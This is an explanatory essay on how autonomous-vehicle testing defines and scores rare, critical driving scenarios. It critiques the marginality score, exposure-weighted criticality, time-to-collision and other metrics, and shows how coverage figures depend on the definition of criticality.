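Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Corner Case Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Testing Based on Naturalistic Driving Data*, turned "rare and risky" into a number. The team, from Jilin University and Wuhan University of Technology, defines corner cases as improbable, high-risk scenarios that tend to expose a driving system's limits. (The paper quotes Koopman, Kane and Black on the difference between edge and corner cases, but with the two terms swapped.) The score is

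scenario marginality = risk × rarity.

The risk term depends only on the lowest time to collision (TTC) in the scenario.

| Lowest TTC | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 1 − 0.2 × TTC |
| 1 to 3 s | 1.05 − 0.25 × TTC |
| 3 to 5 s | 0.75 − 0.15 × TTC |
| 5 s or more, or negative | 0 |

Risk therefore falls from 1 at the moment of contact to 0.8 at one second, 0.3 at three seconds and zero at five.

For the rarity term, an analyst splits the scenario into driving behaviours, such as following or cutting in, and scenario elements, such as the weather and the shape of the road. Each has a probability p, which the team estimated from 2,000 recorded scenarios. Read as a product, in keeping with the "compounding effect" that the paper describes, the term is

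rarity = e^(1 − p₁) × e^(1 − p₂) × … × e^(1 − pₖ),

with one factor for every behaviour and element. Something that always happens contributes a factor of 1, and something that almost never happens contributes about 2.72. A scenario enters the dataset if its marginality reaches 0.8.

Zhao, Li and colleagues recorded about 78 km of driving in Changchun, China, and filmed about ten hours of traffic by drone on a 200 m stretch of expressway. They added highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and dashcam videos of accidents. By their score, corner cases made up 1.29% of highD, 5.15% of their own drone footage and 7.46% of the recordings from the car. The paper lists the accident videos at 100%, but the team did not calculate their scores because it considered them obviously above 0.8.

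To check the dataset, the team compared ten randomly drawn scenarios from it with scenarios from highD and NGSIM, an older collection of highway recordings. The new dataset's average marginality was 2.78 times as high. The sample was very small, but a larger one would not be better evidence, because the team had used the same score to decide what went into the dataset, which almost guaranteed a high average.

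The emergency-braking test is more informative. The system, which used cameras to detect and track other vehicles, avoided a collision in 94.74% of scenarios from the mainstream datasets and 10.53% of those from the new one. These percentages fit 18 and 2 successes out of 19, so the samples were probably small, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

The gap doesn't show that the marginality score finds good tests. Zhao, Li and colleagues picked the corner cases for features such as night, heavy fog and short distances to the obstacle, and the ego vehicle followed a recorded path until the emergency braking took over. They say that some of the vehicles ahead left too little time and space to avoid a collision, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. They also didn't compare the corner cases with scenarios chosen by low TTC alone, so the rarity term may have contributed nothing.

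### The score on simple cases

In the example cut-in, the TTC is 2.5 seconds when the other car enters the lane. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the TTC never falls below that value, and the risk term is 1.05 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.425. The scenario then reaches 0.8 only if its rarity is at least 1.88. A single behaviour with a probability below about 0.37 is rare enough, so a cut-in that appears in a third of all recorded scenarios would count as a corner case.

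The same cut-in scores higher if the ego vehicle reacts late. In the earlier example of late braking, the lowest TTC is 1.4 seconds, which gives a risk of 0.70. The cut-in then counts as marginal if its probability is below about 0.86. So marginality depends partly on how well the recorded driver drove, which is awkward because the score is meant to select tests for a different driver.

Any scenario with a TTC below one second counts as marginal, however common it is, because its risk is above 0.8 and the rarity term cannot be less than 1. For example, a car creeping at 0.5 m/s towards a stationary car 0.4 m ahead, as often happens in car parks, has a TTC of 0.8 seconds and a score of at least 0.84.

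Rarity also makes no difference when the risk term is zero. A flooded road with no other road user nearby scores zero because the TTC calculation includes nothing to collide with. A pedestrian who stays hidden behind a parked van also scores zero, as does a car following another at a distance of 5 m when both are travelling at 30 m/s.

Between one and five seconds, the score depends heavily on the length of the description. Every factor in the rarity term is at least 1, so mentioning another element can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose half of all recorded scenarios include a cut-in. The example then scores 0.425 × e^0.5 = 0.70, too low for a corner case. If the analyst also records that it was daylight, and 70% of the scenarios took place in daylight, the score rises to 0.425 × e^0.8 = 0.95 and the cut-in becomes a corner case, although the traffic is the same. The effect also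 appears in one of the dataset's examples, where three cars in turn change into the ego vehicle's lane and the paper attributes the increased marginality to the "cumulative impact" of these routine manoeuvres.

The rarity term also measures rarity poorly. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred scenarios contributes a factor of 2.69, and one that occurs once in a million contributes 2.72. Two independent elements that each occur half the time also give 2.72 together, although a quarter of all scenarios contain both. The term therefore depends mostly on how many uncertain elements the analyst lists. Describing every scenario with the same list of elements would help, as would replacing the exponentials with the logarithm of the joint probability, which distinguishes one in a hundred from one in a million.

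The threshold for rare behaviour is also generous. Zhao, Li and colleagues label a behaviour rare if its probability is below 0.3, yet four of the six corner cases they describe in detail involve "normal" behaviour, all in sunny or overcast weather. The selected scenarios may still be useful tests, but many seem to have been selected because of a low TTC.

### Danger multiplied by exposure

An older method also multiplies danger by a term for frequency, but there rarity *lowers* the score. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, define the criticality of a scenario x as

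criticality(x) = P(crash | x) × P(x).

The first factor, *manoeuvre challenge*, is the probability of a crash, or of some other event of interest, if the scenario occurs. The second, *exposure frequency*, is the probability of meeting the scenario on the road. Testers draw their tests from a library of scenarios whose criticality exceeds a threshold.

Criticality is a product because the library's purpose is to estimate a crash rate. That rate is the sum of these products, so each scenario's criticality is its contribution to the total. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that testing for it would reveal almost nothing about how safely the car drives. They object that most earlier methods overvalue such worst cases.

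The table shows what happens to the example cut-in as it becomes less common, assuming a crash probability of one in 1,000, a risk term of 0.425 and a description that contains only the cut-in.

| Share of scenarios that include the cut-in | Criticality (challenge × exposure) | Marginality (risk × rarity) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 |
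| 0.01% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.16 |

Criticality falls by a factor of 5,000 from the first row to the last, while marginality rises by 65%. Ranking the same scenarios by each score could produce nearly opposite orders.

Tests meant to estimate a crash rate must give more weight to scenarios with higher exposure, meaning those that occur more often on the road. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) reports three case studies in which its scenario library made evaluation several orders of magnitude faster than on-road testing, with the same accuracy.

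The library is less suited to finding unfamiliar failures. Feng and colleagues estimate exposure from recorded driving, so a scenario missing from the recordings can easily get an exposure of zero and drop out. Because developers rarely publish their software, they estimate manoeuvre challenge with a stand-in for the automated vehicle, which they propose to calibrate on human driving. Such a stand-in would miss errors that people don't make but an automated vehicle might, such as mistaking a yellow raincoat for a road sign. To allow for differences between the stand-in and the real vehicle, the method draws a small share of tests from outside the library, but it picks them at random and may need a great many to find an unusual fault.

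Giving extra weight to rarity makes more sense in a search for faults of that kind, because engineers have usually dealt with common dangers already and the remaining ones are more likely to be uncommon. The marginality score is a crude version of this idea. It misses a large group of faults because it gives no extra weight to common scenes that are missing from the training data. After a search finds a failure, the developer still needs to know its exposure to decide how urgently to fix it.

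### The long tail and the curse of rarity

Both scores apply to one scenario at a time, which can be misleading when there are very many kinds of rare event. Engineers call this a *long tail* or heavy tail. Each kind is so unlikely that a developer could reasonably ignore it, but together they happen often enough to matter.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a vehicle meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets a hazard about every 1,000 miles. In a million miles of test driving, it would meet about 950 of the kinds. If engineers fixed all 950, the average distance between the remaining hazards would rise only to about 1,100 miles. A scenario library that leaves out scenarios below an exposure threshold might contain none of the 10,000 kinds, because each is so rare.

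Rare events can also affect many vehicles at once. In the Safe Autonomy excerpts, Koopman, Kane and Black mention blizzards and the unusual-looking pedestrians who appear at Halloween. A hazard that is rare on average could therefore cause several crashes in one evening, before engineers have time to respond to the first.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is the *curse of rarity* rather than the shape of the tail: safety-critical events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. This would be true even if there were only one kind of critical event. The long tail, by contrast, concerns how many kinds of event share the total risk, and Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without a formal definition.

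A neural network learns in steps, using a batch of examples at each step to estimate how to adjust its parameters. If one scene in a million is safety-critical and a batch contains 1,000 scenes, 99.9% of batches contain no safety-critical scene.

Liu and Feng prove a more general result. Let ρ be the share of critical scenes, and suppose that normal scenes add only noise that averages to zero to the estimated adjustment. Ignoring them then leaves the average adjustment unchanged. If the squared size of a scene's contribution also doesn't depend on whether the scene is critical, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times as high with the normal scenes as without them. If one scene in a million is critical, it is at least a million times as high. Liu and Feng don't expect real training to meet these assumptions exactly, and think the assumptions hold best near the beginning of training.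 The curse also gets worse as a system improves, because a safer vehicle has fewer critical events to learn from.

One possible remedy is to train only on critical data, but which data are critical depends on the task. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in a longer version of the paper that crashes alone may not be enough. A network learning to drive also needs near-misses, because crashes give it no examples of success. For a network that controls the surrounding traffic in a test, they suggest using the crashes most likely to happen in ordinary driving. Some parts of a crash recording may not count as critical, such as the uneventful minutes before another driver does something dangerous.

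Liu and Feng also discuss approaches other than better selection. Developers could build models that reason well enough to need fewer examples, much as people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. They could also make critical events less frequent, for instance with defensive driving or roadside sensors that detect what the vehicle can't.

### What Waymo counts as the long tail

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's researchers, defines the long tail in practice with a list of categories. It presents 4,021 recorded driving segments for testing end-to-end systems, in which one AI model turns camera images into a driving path. According to the paper, these scenarios occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%.

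A search of Waymo's driving logs combined rules with AI models and used 11 categories, including construction, cut-ins, debris on the road, special vehicles such as ambulances, and a category for everything else. Some of the criteria describe plainly unusual events, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, but others, such as merging on a motorway or meeting a group of cyclists, sound routine.

The 0.03% figure comes from a case study of 6,391,012 miles. An automatic search kept 6,888 of those miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of what it had found, which left 0.03% of all miles. Stricter reviewers would have made the long tail look rarer from the same driving. The figure also covers all the categories together, so each one is rarer still. At this rate, a single driver would encounter about three such miles in 10,000, and a fleet that has driven 270 million miles,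 as Waymo's has, would encounter about 80,000.

Xu and colleagues do not use TTC to choose the scenarios, and they point out that it is hard to measure for a shapeless obstacle such as a flock of birds. A flock would also be difficult to score for marginality, although it is the sort of surprise people mean by "edge case".

To compare their dataset with others, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model rate each scene's rarity from 0 to 100, based on images from the front camera. The most extreme tenth of the Waymo scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset scored well above the others throughout. But the researchers told the model to consider complexity and risk as well as long-tail factors, and the model had no traffic counts. A dangerous-looking scene could therefore get a high rarity score even if it happens every day, so these scores cannot show whether dangerous scenes are rare.

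## How far the measures disagree about the same traffic

The table collects the verdicts on the example cut-in at the moment the other car enters the lane.

| Rule | Value for the cut-in | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC), strict | 2.5 s | Below 1.5 s | Not critical |
| TTC, loose | 2.5 s | Below 3 s | Critical |
| Required deceleration | 2 m/s² | Above 3.35 m/s² | Not critical |
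| UN Regulation 157 | 2.5 s | Above 1.18 s | The system must avoid a crash |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | 25 m | Below 114 m | Unsafe |
| Marginality, if half of all scenarios include a cut-in | 0.70 | At least 0.8 | Not marginal |
| Marginality, if 1% do | 1.14 | At least 0.8 | Marginal |

The two TTC rows differ only in the limit. Required deceleration and RSS differ mainly in what they assume about the other car. The required deceleration of 2 m/s² assumes the other car holds its speed, while RSS assumes it brakes as hard as it can. Swapping the assumptions reverses both verdicts. The required deceleration rises to 9 m/s², and the distance the ego vehicle needs under RSS falls to about 22 m, even though the ego vehicle still takes half a second to respond and brakes gently.

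The Regulation 157 verdict is compatible with "not critical", because the system has a firm duty precisely when a cut-in leaves enough room to brake. The marginality rows describe identical driving and differ only in the share of cut-ins in the recordings.

### One set of drives, two metrics

Disagreement over one cut-in would matter less if the metrics gave similar answers over thousands of kilometres. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson tested this in a Swedish research project. They published the main results in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) and described the test in the project's report, *TRUST-ME* (2018). Trained test drivers covered about 250,000 km, mostly in Germany and Sweden. The researchers then used extreme value theory to extrapolate from near-misses to rear-end collisions, once with TTC and once with the brake threat number (BTN), the share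 of the available braking that a driver needs.

At each instant, they considered only the most threatening vehicle ahead. They then kept the worst moments, at least 30 seconds apart to avoid counting one encounter twice, which left about 140,000 values of TTC and 130,000 of BTN. They checked the 600 most extreme values of each measure against video, and used three automatic methods to set the limit beyond which a value counted as extreme.

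| Metric | Limit chosen | Values beyond it | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 2.43 to 2.48 s | 974 to 1,104 | Infinite |
| BTN | 0.17 | 5,429 | 3 million km |
| BTN | 0.19 | 3,477 | Less than 3 million km |
| BTN | 0.34 | 176 | Probably more than 3.74 million km |

With time to collision (TTC), the fitted curve ended before reaching zero, so the model implied that these drivers would never run into the car ahead, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. An earlier analysis of 21,000 km of driving found the same contrast between the metrics.

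The researchers compared these estimates with a figure from German accident statistics, 3.85 million km between rear-end collisions caused by the driver behind. That figure seems to be twice what it should be. Germany had about 384,000 rear-end accidents in 740 billion km of driving, and counting one vehicle at the back in each accident gives 1.93 million km. The estimate of 3 million km is consistent with either figure, because its 90% interval runs from 1.22 to 8.38 million km. The estimate from the 0.34 limit is consistent only with 3.85 million km, but it could still be right, since rested professional drivers may well crash less often than average.

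BTN clearly did better than TTC here, but the result supports BTN less strongly than it appears to. The limit that gave the estimate of 3 million km fitted the most severe events poorly, and those events matter most when extrapolating to crashes. Without accident statistics for comparison, an analyst would have had little reason to prefer that estimate to the much longer one.

The metrics also selected different traffic. Most of the 1,000 most extreme events by TTC happened at less than 10 m/s, but almost none of the 1,000 most extreme by BTN did. A developer who built a test catalogue from the TTC list would therefore get mainly slow queues, whereas the BTN list would give mainly faster roads.

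Nilsson and colleagues blame TTC's dependence on speed, which means that two situations with the same TTC can differ in their chance of a crash. They note that TTC worked well in another team's study of head-on collisions during overtaking, where the time a driver needs to finish the manoeuvre varies less.

The choice of metric can matter much less in a simulator. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, summarises a study of a cruise-control system in simulated cut-ins. The method, *subset simulation*, starts with random cut-ins, keeps those closest to failure by the chosen metric, generates variations on them and repeats until failures are common. If each round keeps a tenth of the runs, five rounds reach events with a probability of about one in 100,000. Every metric tested gave a failure rate fairly close to the true one, although those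 based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable did slightly better.

Subset simulation uses a metric only to rank runs, whereas extreme value theory fits a curve to the metric's values. The simulated runs were also all cut-ins, so the values did not need to be comparable between a motorway and a traffic jam. TTC may therefore be good enough to guide a search within one type of scenario but useless for estimating a crash rate from mixed driving.

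*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which assesses methods of reducing test effort, identifies only one significant threat to the validity of extrapolating from near-misses, which is that the data may not meet the mathematical conditions. Whether they do depends partly on the metric. Nilsson and colleagues point out that the risk of a driver having a heart attack does not show up in near-misses at all, so no choice of metric would include it in the estimate.

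### Measuring different things

Metrics can disagree because they measure different aspects of danger, because they are based on different assumptions about what happens next, or because errors in the data affect them differently. Better sensors can reduce only the disagreement caused by data errors.

In *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung (2017) notes that time headway reflects a vehicle's exposure to sudden events, while TTC reflects how soon a predicted collision would happen. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same tailgating car without either being wrong.

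Gamerdinger and colleagues provide the largest comparison, although their traffic is simulated. They applied six metrics to 5.46 million labelled objects, each of which is one road user in one frame, seen from a vehicle in a crash scenario. The table covers all types of road user, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Metric | Critical objects flagged | Flags that were correct | Flags per 100 critical objects |
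|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 8% | 99% | 8 |
| Crash index function, which adds severity | 6% | 17% | 37 |
| RSS | 24% | 70% | 34 |
| Modified TTC, which allows for acceleration | 28% | 8% | 357 |
| SACRED, a set of distance rules for motorways | 80% | 8% | 1,037 |
| Time to accident | 97% | 8% | 1,259 |

Time to accident produced about 150 times as many flags as TTC. This ratio depends only on the number of flags, so it holds whichever labels are right. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that time to accident marked nearly every object as critical, so the 8% of its flags that were correct must be close to the share of critical objects in the whole dataset. Modified TTC and SACRED had the same share of correct flags, so they did hardly better than picking objects at random.

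Some of this spread comes from the thresholds, and some from using metrics in situations they weren't designed for. SACRED, for example, was poorly suited to city traffic. The labels are also broad. They include objects that could reach the ego vehicle's path, so a metric built to detect imminent collisions will miss many of them.

The usual metrics do not detect some dangers. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure for ordinary car-following in which the driver behind is accelerating and closing in, but no conflict has yet developed. The measure accounts for reaction time and braking capability. Extreme value theory leaves these states out because it extrapolates from the most severe conflicts that happened.

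*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) compares TTC and required acceleration with automatically recognised hazards in one recorded encounter between two road users. The software detected that their view of each other was blocked before the encounter became critical. Neither metric includes visibility, so both can indicate how close the road users came to colliding without showing why they might have noticed each other late.

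### Different futures

Even a single metric can give conflicting values for one scene, depending on how the scene develops. *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024) tests this by simulating hundreds of continuations of a recorded scene. The resulting values rarely followed a normal distribution, so an average could be a poor summary. In one example, the researchers could not calculate some metrics for the recorded continuation but could for some of the simulated ones. A search of the recording alone would have missed a scene that could easily have become dangerous.

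For another starting scene, every continuation had a worst-case TTC below the threshold suggested in the literature. The metric therefore doesn't help to choose which continuations to test, though it may still help to select the scene. Lin and Althoff's toolbox calculates many metrics on the same scenario in one framework, which helps to rule out incompatible data formats as the cause of a disagreement. In their urban scene, the gap between ordinary and worst-case TTC came from the predictions.

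Predictions also get worse further into the future. According to *HERMES*, the conflict predictor for intersections, a 2024 study by Chen and others found that TTC performed less well when predicting more than about two seconds ahead. The example cut-in starts at 2.5 seconds, so classifying it with the loose 3-second limit relies on a constant-speed prediction that is already doubtful at that range.

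### Errors in the recordings

Most comparisons on real traffic use vehicle positions that software extracted from video, and small errors in those positions can change whether a measure classes a situation as critical. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) describes a way to measure these errors. The researchers marked 40 control points along 2.2 km of road filmed from the air and went through the video frame by frame to find when each vehicle passed each point. They then compared the distances the software had calculated with these manual measurements, which were accurate only to about 0.3 m and a thirtieth of a second.

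They used these errors to calculate the errors in the spacing and relative speed of two vehicles, assuming the two vehicles' errors were independent. The typical error in a difference is then √2 times the error for one vehicle. If the software makes the same mistake for both vehicles, for instance because the camera moved, part of the error cancels.

Suppose each vehicle's measured speed has a typical error of 0.5 m/s, which makes the typical error in their closing speed 0.7 m/s. The example cut-in then has a calculated TTC between about 2.3 and 2.7 seconds, and neither TTC verdict changes. The car creeping towards another at 1 m/s from 2.5 m away has the same true TTC, but its calculated TTC could range from just under 1.5 seconds to 8.5 seconds. Its required deceleration would stay below 0.6 m/s², well below the 3.35 m/s² limit. Noise can therefore add to TTC's bias towards slow traffic.

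*HERMES* also cites 2026 findings by Liu and others on measures that tracking software derives from video. Post-encroachment time (PET) was generally more robust than TTC, but both were less reliable than values calculated from the true trajectories. Sources of error included jittery positions, missed detections, blocked views and *identity switches*, in which the software confuses one road user with another.

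PET's advantage makes sense because its formula contains no speeds. A position error of 0.3 m shifts the time of leaving the conflict area by only 0.03 seconds for a car travelling at 10 m/s, but by 0.2 seconds for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, which could easily matter near a threshold. PET also needs a clear exit time. *FLUID* (2025), which presents a dataset of dense traffic at a signalised intersection, uses the gap between the two entry times instead of PET to clean its recordings, because the exit time was ambiguous.

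Tracking software can detect one vehicle twice. The two copies then appear to be two vehicles in constant contact, which would score as extremely dangerous on almost any closeness metric. *FLUID* uses TTC and the gap between entry times to tell lasting duplicates from brief overlaps. Without this check, an analyst could mistake duplicates for the most critical events in a recording.

### Whether combining metrics helps

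The simplest ways to combine metrics are a *union*, which flags a scenario if any metric does, and an *intersection*, which flags it only if all of them do. The example cut-in is critical under a union of the TTC, required-deceleration and RSS rules, but not under their intersection.

Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled an object critical if TTC, RSS and the crash index function all flagged it, or if it met a rule based on reachable areas. The crash index function flagged only 6% of all objects labelled critical. If the labelling and the evaluation used the same thresholds, the three measures together produced at most 6% of the labels, and the reachable-area rule must have produced the rest.

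A union of the same three metrics would do better, but it would still find only 38% of the critical objects even if no two metrics flagged the same one. Adding time to accident would raise this to at least 97%, but the union would then flag almost everything. A union is useful when each metric covers a different danger and raises few false alarms, which is not true of these metrics.

A learned score can weight each measurement differently in different situations. The best classifier that Gamerdinger and colleagues trained found 94% of the objects they had labelled critical, with few false alarms. That is far better than any union of the six metrics could do, but it only shows that the classifier reproduces the researchers' own labels well.

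*HERMES* offers some evidence that the way a model combines measurements matters. It represents road users as points in a network and attaches measures such as spacing and relative speed to the links between them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its detection rate was 95.7%, compared with 81.0% for the best transformer model and 61.5% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. At a second, broadly similar intersection, it detected 91.5% at the same false-alarm rate without further training. The experiment did not include a single metric with a well-chosen threshold for comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain came from combining measurements at all.

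*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the risk a driver perceives with the physical risk of an interaction. A *driver risk field* maps perceived danger onto an area around the car's expected path, with a look-ahead distance that adapts to speed. A second model estimates physical risk from kinetic energy and from the positions and outlines of the vehicles. The two risks can differ a great deal. For example, a driver may feel uneasy beside a lorry that stays in its lane, but feel at ease when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

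The researchers calculated the combined risk along recorded trajectories and trained a neural network to predict it from the preceding few moments of traffic. The network can rank a large collection of recordings without repeating the slow calculation for every frame. On the *FLUID* data, it ranked a randomly chosen hazardous segment above a harmless one 79% of the time. Its score of 0.792 on this measure was 9.1% better than that of PODAR, an earlier risk model.

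This accuracy is useful for deciding which recordings to examine first but would be poor for deciding which to discard. The perceived risk is also calculated from trajectories and is not a record of what the drivers felt. Because the training values come from what happened next in each recording, the network can learn to give a low score to a scene that ended well by luck.

### Matching the metric to the purpose

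Westhofen and colleagues propose a *suitability analysis* for choosing a set of metrics. An engineer first specifies the application, such as monitoring risk while the vehicle drives or filtering recordings for a test catalogue, and lists its requirements. A monitor has to produce results quickly and before a collision, which rules out PET. A filter can run afterwards, but it needs high sensitivity so that it misses few critical scenarios. The engineer then compares these requirements with the reviewed properties of each metric and chooses a set of metrics that together meet them.

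For a filter, they express the aim in terms of sets:

missed scenarios = truly critical scenarios − (those flagged by metric 1 ∪ those flagged by metric 2 ∪ …).

Engineers want to miss few scenarios. In motorway recordings, TTC would find many dangerous approaches from behind but miss other kinds of danger, so Westhofen and colleagues consider it essential to use several metrics there. Adding metrics can only reduce the number of missed scenarios, but it usually increases false alarms, and how many are acceptable depends on the application.

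Nobody has a list of the truly critical scenarios, so the engineer cannot calculate which ones a metric misses and has to rely on experts to judge how well each metric would do. The review behind the analysis also relied on expert judgement. Westhofen and colleagues assembled the applications, properties and metrics from their own knowledge rather than a systematic literature search, and argue that their varied backgrounds make the selection representative. Writing down the requirements at least lets someone else challenge the choice of metric, which is harder when a team uses TTC out of habit.

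Experiments can correct such judgements, and the Swedish drives show why they should. Westhofen and colleagues describe TTC as a reliable indicator for an emergency braking system that follows another car. Nilsson and colleagues studied the same kind of traffic, but when they used TTC to estimate a crash rate, it predicted no collisions. An expert who matched metrics only to types of traffic would have approved TTC for both tasks.

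## Why coverage of rare events depends on the definition

Developers often sum up a test campaign by its *coverage*, the share of a stated set of scenarios that the campaign has exercised. If C is the set of critical scenarios,

coverage = tested scenarios in C / all scenarios in C.

The definition of criticality decides which scenarios belong to C, so it fixes the denominator before anyone runs a test.

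### One test campaign, several coverage figures

Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 cut-ins (the numbers are invented). Of these, 200 are critical under definition A, 80 under definition B, and 40 under both. The developer tests 190 of the 200 that are critical under definition A and reports 95% coverage.

An auditor who uses definition B gets a much lower figure. The campaign has tested between 30 and 40 of B's 80 cut-ins, depending on how many of the ten that the developer left out are also on B's list. Even if the developer tested those ten, coverage under B would be only 50%, because the other half of B's cut-ins are not on A's list.

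| Set in the denominator | Size | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Flagged by B | 80 | 30 to 40 | 37.5% to 50% |
| Flagged by A or B | 240 | 190 | 79% |
| All recorded cut-ins | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% |

Real metrics can differ much more than A and B do. One of the metrics compared earlier produced about 150 times as many flags as another on the same traffic.

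Moving a threshold has the same effect as changing the definition. If the developer loosens A's threshold until it flags 400 cut-ins, coverage falls to 47.5% even though the tests have not changed. If the ten untested cut-ins are the mildest on the list, tightening the threshold slightly removes them and coverage rises to 100%. A developer should therefore fix the threshold before choosing the tests.

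When parameters are continuous, C contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so the developer has to divide it into cells and count those. Zhao and colleagues say that coverage criteria lack credibility partly because such divisions are arbitrary. Suppose the 190 tests fill 190 of 200 cells in a space with three parameters. Halving the cell width along each parameter turns the 200 cells into 1,600, and the same tests then fill at most 12% of them.

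The recordings may also contain no examples of a rare event. A kind of cut-in that accounts for one in 100,000 cut-ins has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 recorded cut-ins. In that case, the denominator excludes it under every definition of coverage, and a campaign can reach 100% coverage without testing it.

### What coverage metrics count

Coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure, for example, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), written for the European safety-assurance project SUNRISE, reviews the coverage metrics developed for driving and sorts them by two properties. Alexander and colleagues proposed these in 2015, saying that a good coverage metric should be a percentage and that testers should realistically be able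 to reach 100%.

The number of kilometres driven meets neither requirement because it has no maximum. A measure that de Gelder and others proposed in 2019 to judge whether a set of recordings is large enough has the same problem. It is the uncertainty in an estimate of how often each combination of scenario parameters occurs in traffic. This uncertainty ranges from zero, which would take infinite data, to infinity, so it is hard to say at what value the recordings are sufficient.

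Glasmacher and colleagues calculate coverage as a percentage by treating each recorded scenario as a small ellipsoid in the parameter space. They divide the total space the ellipsoids cover by the space that recordings would eventually cover, which they forecast by extending a growth curve. On this curve, only infinite data would give 100% coverage.

Coverage metrics that can reach 100% need a list of things to cover, which somebody has to write in advance or extract from recordings. The table gives examples from the review.

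| What the metric counts | What 100% means | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Values of each parameter | Every value occurs in some test | Dangerous combinations of values |
| Tags for the operational design domain, such as "rain" | Scenarios exist for every tag | Dangerous versions of those scenarios |
| Moments in a recording | Enough scenarios describe every moment | Anything that nobody recorded |
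| Relevant road users in a recording | Every one of them appears in a scenario | Road users that the rule for relevance leaves out |
| Neurons in the vehicle's neural network | Every neuron has been active in some test | Wrong outputs from active neurons |

A metric by Weissensteiner and colleagues belongs in the first row, because it considers each continuous parameter separately. If a logical scenario has three parameters with ten values each, ten tests are enough to use every value once and score 100%, but they include only ten of the 1,000 combinations. A crash that happens at only one combination of gap, closing speed and road grip would have about a 1% chance of being found.

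In 2024, De Gelder and others proposed the metrics in the next three rows to check whether a scenario database describes the operational design domain and the recordings behind it. The metrics suit that purpose, but they are weak evidence of safety because a developer could cover every tag with easy scenarios. For example, a cut-in at 25 m in the rain has the same tags as one at 8 m.

A low coverage score isn't always a fault either. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel, which no test campaign needs to cover. Someone has to decide which gaps matter, and for critical scenarios that decision again requires a definition of criticality.

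Some coverage measures exclude rare events from the denominator by design. UN Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and de Gelder and colleagues describe how Nakamura and others quantified "foreseeable" for cut-ins. They fitted a distribution to each parameter, assumed that the parameters were independent, and counted as foreseeable the range that contains 99% of the distribution. If a fleet encounters a million cut-ins, about 10,000 will fall outside that range, and full coverage of the foreseeable cases would include none of them. The range may still be a sensible limit on a manufacturer's responsibility.

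### Failures outside the critical set

Zhao and colleagues propose to measure something else, the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational design domain, with each scenario as likely as it is in real traffic. For any critical set C, this failure probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(C) × P(failure in C) + P(not C) × P(failure outside C).

Testing scenarios in C provides evidence only about the first product. A vehicle can pass every test in C and still have any failure rate outside it, which is why Zhao and colleagues say the remaining risk is unknown even after 100% coverage.

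In the invented example, definition A flags 2% of cut-ins. If the vehicle fails in 1% of those and 0.01% of the others, 10,000 cut-ins would produce 2 failures inside the flagged set and 0.98 outside it. A developer who found and fixed every fault inside the set would reach 100% coverage, but about a third of the original failures would remain. If the failure rate outside the set were 0.1%, coverage would still be 100%, but about five-sixths of the original failures would remain.

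The total failure probability does not depend on the definition of criticality. Replacing A with B moves some failures from one product to the other but leaves their sum unchanged. Two developers who disagree about which cut-ins are critical can therefore still compare failure probabilities, but not coverage.

The failure probability depends on how "failure" and "scenario" are defined. Zhao and colleagues let "failure" mean a crash, a near-miss or a human taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about. They also ask whether a failure probability per trip would be better than one per scenario. Traffic has no natural boundaries between scenarios, and an analyst who cuts the same drives into twice as many scenarios roughly halves the failure probability per scenario.

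A narrow critical set is good enough if it contains nearly all failures. A set defined by a kinematic metric may well do so for crashes caused by a lack of time or braking, but probably not for perception failures.

### Estimating the total from chosen tests

Developers do not have to choose between testing dangerous scenarios and estimating the total. *Importance sampling* lets them test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) the probability that the testers pick it, then after n tests

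estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed tests.

A failure in a scenario that the testers picked 25 times as often as it occurs therefore counts as a twenty-fifth of a failure.

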